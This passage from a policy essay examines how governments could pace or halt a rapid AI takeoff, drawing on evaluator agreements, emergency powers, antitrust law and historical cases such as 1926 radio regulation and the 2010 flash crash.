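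OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), they publish independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A White House accord in September encouraged similar arrangements across the industry, but it is only "morally binding", a phrase Kornbluh quotes.

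The redactions can matter a lot, as they did in METR's report on Anthropic, and delays would matter more as progress accelerated. A law could fix much of this by requiring evaluators to give the government a full, confidential report immediately and publish a redacted version later, which is roughly how bank examiners already work.

Evaluators also can't currently stop anything. Amodei's plan would give them that power, but governments are still working out what the job involves. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

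Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 despite having examiners and a legal trigger for intervention. Its supervisors had 31 open findings against it at the time, about three times as many as at similar banks. But the law's automatic responses depended on capital, and the bank's official capital looked healthy because it excluded large losses on bonds the bank had not yet sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion on a Thursday, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

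A standby power worked much better. On the Sunday, the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits under an exception in the same 1991 law. The exception requires the agreement of the Treasury secretary and two-thirds of the board members at both the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer. They agreed within a weekend. An AI law could require several bodies to agree in the same way and still be fast enough for any takeoff that lasted months.

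### What a president can already do

The US government can also act quickly under powers it already has. Goldstein recounts in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The department cited national security but didn't say what the concern was. Congress did not vote, and no agency had to publish a test or standard first.

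The order shows that officials can restrict a particular model almost immediately. It is weaker evidence that they could slow a takeoff, because American staff could still use the models to build better ones. To enforce an order against internal research, officials would also need to know which computers were running it. By Kornbluh's figures, the Food and Drug Administration spends about 200 times as much on overseeing drugs as the entire budget of the government's AI testing centre.

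Courts can undo an order that goes too far, but they need time. In April 1952 President Truman had the Commerce Department seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful 55 days later, which was exceptionally fast. An unlawful order that lasted 55 days would cover nearly a third of a six-month takeoff. A lawful order might also fail if a judge suspended it during the case.

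Executive power also depends on one person's willingness to use it. Kornbluh reports that Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI. A trigger written into law would still bind a president who felt that way, at least if someone else could sue to enforce it. Kornbluh therefore wants citizens and state attorneys general to have that right.

### Can anyone define the trigger?

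A trigger has to describe something that officials can recognise and developers can't easily avoid. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses how hard it is to tell recursive self-improvement apart from routine AI development. The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" in Amodei's waiting period raises the same problem. A company could release a series of internal upgrades that each made research 10% faster and claim that none was significant, even though seven of them would nearly double the speed of research.

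A numerical trigger would be clearer, but people would argue about the number. Constantin reports that Anthropic has said it meets its own threshold, a doubled pace of progress, yet some of METR's estimates were above that threshold and others were below it. If a legal duty depended on the figure being above 2, a company could avoid the duty by choosing a method that gave 1.8.

Triggers based on safety are also hard to judge and may come too late. Under one popular plan, a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model was safe before deploying it, and stop development if it couldn't. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that this could halt a company too late, since development may not slow as quickly as expected and thieves could steal new methods before any dangerous model existed. Nobody currently knows how to prove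 that a very capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements under strong pressure to approve. Westover expects them to end up approving companies that carry on dangerously. The criticism also applies to Amodei's demand that safety keep up with capability, since someone would have to judge whether it has.

The best reply is to choose triggers that need little judgement. An inspector can check when a company finished training a model, or what share of its computers it uses for research, far more easily than whether a model is safe. The law could add up small upgrades, so that the wait began once a model was substantially better than the last one that completed a wait. It could also presume that a model had crossed that threshold unless the company showed otherwise. Simple triggers will sometimes stop harmless work, but a company can appeal, whereas a missed takeoff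 may be impossible to correct.

Drafting these details will take time, which is a reason to start now. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would involve, which lets opponents attack ideas that supporters don't hold. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, once rapid progress or a run of accidents frightens them, and to use a bad mechanism if nobody has worked out a good one by then.

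### Who might misuse the powers

A government that can shut down any AI model in an emergency can also use that power to threaten the model's owner. Chan and colleagues worry that a government could slow every company except its favourite, and this worry is more pressing when the government can give the order without a trial or a published reason. Emergencies can also last for decades. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and American presidents renewed it every year for more than forty years.

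David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, sees a danger in giving the government any control over releases, calling AI "too powerful to centralize" (Fortune, 2026). Legislators can reduce the risk by making emergency orders expire after a few weeks unless a court or legislature extends them, and by requiring the government to treat companies in the same position alike. Kornbluh points out that these protections have become harder to build into an agency, because the Supreme Court now lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. Writing specific duties into law would leave an agency less room for favouritism, but would also make it less able to respond to surprises.

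Sacks has also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). A rich company can afford mandatory audits more easily than a start-up can. But the plan would cover only companies near the frontier, and a waiting period would hurt the leader most, because it has the best new model to hold back. Investors may not expect a wait to do much harm. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day wait, though they had fallen the week before and may have risen for other reasons.

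Federal rules would do more to protect leading companies if they overrode stricter state rules, but Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further and existing liability intact (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agrees with both points, although he thinks the safety standards Anthropic is trying to spread are far too low.

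### What waiting would cost

Slower AI development could also delay cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A waiting period would delay cures less than a general pause, because hospitals and laboratories could use the new model as soon as it passed its safety tests, and only its successors would arrive later. An emergency shutdown would do much more harm, because it would take a working model away from people who relied on it.

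Sacks argues that testing would "create long queues" and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same limits. The Fortune article replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though a sandwich shop there faces more federal regulation than an AI company. The comparison doesn't address his point about China, because opening a restaurant a month late doesn't put the United States behind a rival country.

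Goldstein notes that new frontier models have appeared about every four months. If each one doubled the speed of research and had a 90-day wait, American developers would lose about four and a half months a year. A seven-month lead over China would then disappear in about 19 months if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. With 14-day waits, the lead would last about ten years.

The AI Futures Project, however, argues that limits on American companies would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. This argument is strongest if Chinese companies depend on copying. It would fail if a Chinese company could automate its own research, and then only an agreement between the two countries would solve the problem. In a June report that Goldstein quotes, Anthropic said that a real slowdown would require leading companies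 in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check one another.

### Slowing down together

American companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

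The subscribers would have to show that the companies agreed with one another, which is much harder than showing that they said similar things. A company can also slow down on its own, as Anthropic has with its 14-day wait. But a company that fears being overtaken will want to know that its rivals are waiting too. The easiest way to arrange that is to talk to them, and antitrust lawyers warn against that kind of conversation.

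Most of the antitrust experts a business group consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Their caution is understandable, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI could easily go on to discuss prices. Guidance can also be quick. During the Covid pandemic, American antitrust agencies promised to answer companies' questions about joint health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A similar promise for AI safety would work even in a fast takeoff.

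A law that set the trigger and the waiting period would largely avoid the problem. Each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals, and it would know that they had to wait too.

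## How far can past failures of regulation guide us?

Regulators who lost control of taxis, encryption and file sharing took years to regain it, if they ever did. Regulators of American radio in 1926 and the stock market in 2010 regained control within a year. These two cases show what a quick recovery requires and why it would be harder during a takeoff.

### American radio

Congress wrote the Radio Act of 1912 with messages between ships and shore in mind. Kirkpatrick explains in *Regulation Before Regulation* that Congress did not foresee how many people would want to use the airwaves, or what for. When broadcasting began in the early 1920s, Secretary of Commerce Herbert Hoover kept order by assigning each station a frequency and operating hours. Most stations accepted this, although it was unclear whether he had the power to do it.

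In 1923 an appeals court ruled that Hoover had to license anyone who met the law's basic requirements, according to the Federal Judicial Center. Zenith, a radio manufacturer, then challenged the conditions he put on licences. Bethel University's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc* explains that Zenith could broadcast only from 10 to midnight on Thursdays, and only when a Denver station wasn't using the same frequency. Zenith admitted breaking these terms. In April 1926 a federal court ruled that Hoover couldn't impose them, and on 8 July the Justice Department agreed.

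Stations then chose their own frequencies, power and hours. Almost 200 new stations went on the air by late February 1927, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Broadcasting Co., Inc. et al. v. United States et al* (1943). The Federal Radio Commission (1927), which took over that March, had to fit 732 stations onto 89 frequencies, an average of eight on each. It found 129 stations broadcasting between the regular frequencies, where each interfered with the channels above and below. Another 41 used or overlapped channels reserved for Canada.

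The court ruling caused this collapse at least as much as the technology did. The airwaves were filling up anyway, but the number of stations rose by more than a third in under eight months, just after Hoover lost the power to prevent it. President Trump's 30-day review of new AI models also relies on companies' cooperation, so it has the same weakness.

Kahn's *Documents of American Broadcasting* (1984) dates the new Radio Act to 23 February 1927, seven and a half months after the Justice Department's opinion. Congress acted that quickly only because it had been working on radio bills for years. Both houses had passed their own versions by early July 1926, but for most of the crisis they could not agree on a single bill.

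Recovery was faster once the law existed. The Federal Radio Commission first met on 15 March and held public hearings two weeks later. On 24 April it issued temporary permits that excluded the in-between frequencies, and it expected all 129 stations using them to leave within about ten days. New licences took effect on 15 June. The commission had almost no money, so it did this with a tiny staff and rooms lent by the Commerce Department. It could act quickly because a station can't broadcast in secret. But there were still too many stations, and the *FRC Annual Report* for 1928 shows the commission was still closing some and moving others that year.

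### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, when American markets were already nervous about Europe's economy, one firm used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion (Chilton, 2010, *Crash Cart*). The contracts were bets on the level of the stock market. The firm had set the program to sell a fixed share of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Other automated traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

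The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered most of the loss. InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010) puts the temporary loss at $862 billion in 20 minutes.

Stock exchanges already had a rule for halting the whole market if the Dow fell by 10 percent. The Dow fell by at most 9.16 percent, according to *Regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes*, a post on LessWrong, so trading continued even as a few companies' shares sold for a penny. A safeguard at the futures exchange worked better. It automatically paused trading for five seconds, before any official could have decided to do so, and prices there began to recover soon afterwards.

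The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, asked the exchanges to propose a remedy. They suggested pausing trading in any large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The SEC (2010) approved this on 10 June, five weeks after the crash, and expected the exchanges to start the next day. The final official report on the causes came out almost four months later, so the SEC had acted before it fully understood what had happened. It limited the risk of a mistake by approving the pauses as a trial that would end in December.

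The SEC could move quickly after the flash crash because it already had legal authority over the exchanges' rules. It also had good records. Investigators knew that about 250 firms had traded the main futures contract in the crucial hour, and that one of them had only sold between 2.32 and 2.51 pm, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The SEC needed cooperation only from a few exchanges and the brokers' own regulator. White & Case's *SEC Approves Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* notes that the new rules made every trading venue pause at the same time, so traders couldn't move to another one.

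The exchanges also had a reason to help, since frightened investors trade less and a five-minute pause costs them very little. Changes that needed more work took longer. A lower threshold for halting the whole market, a 7 percent fall, took effect in April 2013, nearly three years after the crash, and first stopped trading in March 2020. A complete record of every order was still several years away in 2012.

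### What failed, and how long repairs took

A rule can fail because it measures the wrong thing, people move their activity to where officials don't control it, officials lack legal authority, or officials don't detect a breach.

| Case | What failed | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Measure: the fall in the whole market | Pauses for individual shares | 5 weeks |
| Data Encryption Standard | Measure: a fixed key length | A stronger standard | 5 years |
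| High-performance computers | Measure: the speed of a single machine | A different measure | 10 years |
| SALT I | Measure: launchers, when warheads mattered more | A treaty that cut warheads | 19 years |
| Taxi medallions | Control point: hailing a cab in the street | Limits on app cars | 7 years |
| Napster | Control point: a central index of songs | A ruling against its successors, though file sharing continued | 6 years |
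| Encryption exports | Control point: companies selling software | The government dropped most of the controls | Never repaired |
| American radio | Legal authority | A new law and commission | 7½ months to the law, 11 to new licences |
| Montreal Protocol | Detection of new CFC-11 emissions | Emissions fell after scientists traced them | About 6 years |

The times are rough because they start from different kinds of events, such as Uber's arrival in New York or the signing of SALT I. Even so, only the radio and stock market repairs would be finished within a fast takeoff.

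Regulators had the most trouble when they lost their point of control. New York regained some influence by regulating the app cars directly, but nobody could recall copies of a song or an encryption program. In the other cases, a better measure or a new law restored much of what regulators had lost, though sometimes only after many years. These cases are too few to do more than suggest where to look for trouble.

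In both quick recoveries, the regulated companies wanted the regulator to succeed. Broadcasters lost listeners when stations drowned one another out, and exchanges lost business when investors stopped trusting prices. People sharing music had no such interest. AI developers are somewhere in between. Several of their leaders have asked for a slower pace, but each company would gain if it kept going while the others slowed down.

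### Successes and selection bias

These nine cases are a biased sample because most of them are well known because they went wrong. The political scientists Collier and Mahoney discuss how choosing cases by their outcome can undermine a study's conclusions. Even if every failure on the list involved a slow legislature, that wouldn't show that slow legislatures cause failure, since the successes might have involved equally slow ones. The cases can show that something is possible, such as repairing a radio law within a year, but not how often it happens.

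Regulation has also succeeded. In July 1974, leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The US government issued safety guidelines in June 1976, years before the first drug made this way went on sale. It had fairly few laboratories to oversee, and many of them depended on its funding. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* uses 1970s biotechnology as one of three precedents for AI, but warns that none is a perfect analogy. International rules can work too. RWTH Aachen University's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that countries founded a telegraph union in 1865 because messages had to cross borders.

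Technologies that people decided not to build are easy to overlook, so lists of regulatory failures may understate how often governments and companies hold back. An essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog argues that the usual pessimism about restraint looks excessive given the historical record.

### Does the law always lag behind?

The LessWrong notes estimate how long governments took to respond to several technologies. Telephone hacking began in the 1960s, but Congress passed its main computer crime law only in the mid-1980s. Driverless cars completed a desert course in 2005, and Nevada passed the first law on them in 2011. The notes conclude that political systems usually need years to respond, so even an AI takeoff lasting half a decade could be over before politicians had any real control.

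Estimates of how long regulation takes to follow a new technology depend heavily on the starting date. The United States passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight and eight years after regular airmail flights began. Britain regulated aviation in 1920, so the delay can't have depended on the technology alone.

*Does Technology Drive Law?* (Jones, 2017) argues that new technology doesn't force the law to change. If it did, the same technology would lead to the same legal changes in every country. American and Canadian patent laws used almost identical language, yet the United States granted a patent on a mouse engineered to develop cancer and Canada's Supreme Court refused one. Legal choices also shape how people develop and use a technology. On this view, a delay in regulation partly reflects what a country wants.

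Kolacz and Quintavalla, in *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation*, studied money, windmills and data storage over several centuries. They found that regulators usually respond when a technology changes society, regardless of how fast it is improving. In 1444 a Dutch water authority ordered drainage mills to run whenever there was enough wind. As mills multiplied, they pumped so much water into the storage channels that nearby farms risked flooding. Authorities began requiring permits, and in 1562 the authority that had issued the 1444 order set a fixed water level. When the Netherlands promoted wind turbines in the 1970s, noise rules followed within a few years.

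Three technologies, mostly in two countries, are too few cases to establish a general rule. But if Kolacz and Quintavalla are right, governments would probably respond late to an internal takeoff, because it would change daily life little at first.

Many new technologies need no new law. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives the electric can opener as an example. Problems can arise when a new activity needs its own rules, when nobody knows how an old rule applies, when a rule covers too much or too little, or when the reason for a rule has disappeared. She doubts that legislators can prevent all these problems by avoiding any mention of particular technologies. She would rely more on agencies, courts and law reform bodies that can keep adjusting the rules. The SEC's five-week response supports her view, but the radio case shows that an agency needs secure legal authority to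 make such adjustments.

Other writers defend delay. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid technological change often doesn't call for rapid lawmaking, and that fear can lead to bad laws. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, compares passing an AI bill to making an investment under uncertainty, where it can be better to keep one's options open and learn more first.

Whether to wait for clearer evidence before regulating depends on how much harm happens during the wait. Suppose there is an even chance that a danger is real, and a law would prevent 100 units of harm if it is and waste 10 if it isn't. Passing the law now has an average net benefit of 45 units. Waiting until the answer is clear avoids the waste, but it is better on average only if less than a tenth of the harm happens first. That condition might often hold in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the answer could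 become clear only after most of the harm was done.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Apart from the flash crash, these cases unfolded over months or years, and most of the damage was limited or reversible. Radio stations could return to their old frequencies, and after the flash crash the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Nobody could undo the theft of a dangerous model or the release of an engineered virus, so a five-week response that was fast enough for the stock market might be far too slow for AI.

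The technologies also didn't speed up their own development. Another 200 radio stations didn't help engineers invent better radios. The program behind the flash crash came closest, because its sales increased the trading volume that determined how fast it sold. But that loop lasted only minutes and didn't improve the software. If AI were advancing at ten times the old pace, the SEC's five weeks would allow almost a year's worth of progress, and the seven and a half months before the Radio Act would allow more than six years' worth.

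In some ways, AI may be easier to control than songs or encryption programs, since a takeoff would probably depend on a few companies' data centres. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer thinks differences like this should decide which precedent a government follows. He suggests that rules like those for nuclear technology may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build, and dependent on equipment inspectors can monitor. If dangerous AI is easy to obtain, he thinks the governance of genetic engineering may be a better model, and he advises caution about copying the approach to encryption.

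Better algorithms could make dangerous AI easy to obtain partway through a takeoff, and a government that had copied the nuclear rules would then have to change its approach. If AI were advancing at ten times the old pace, the government might have months to do so instead of years.
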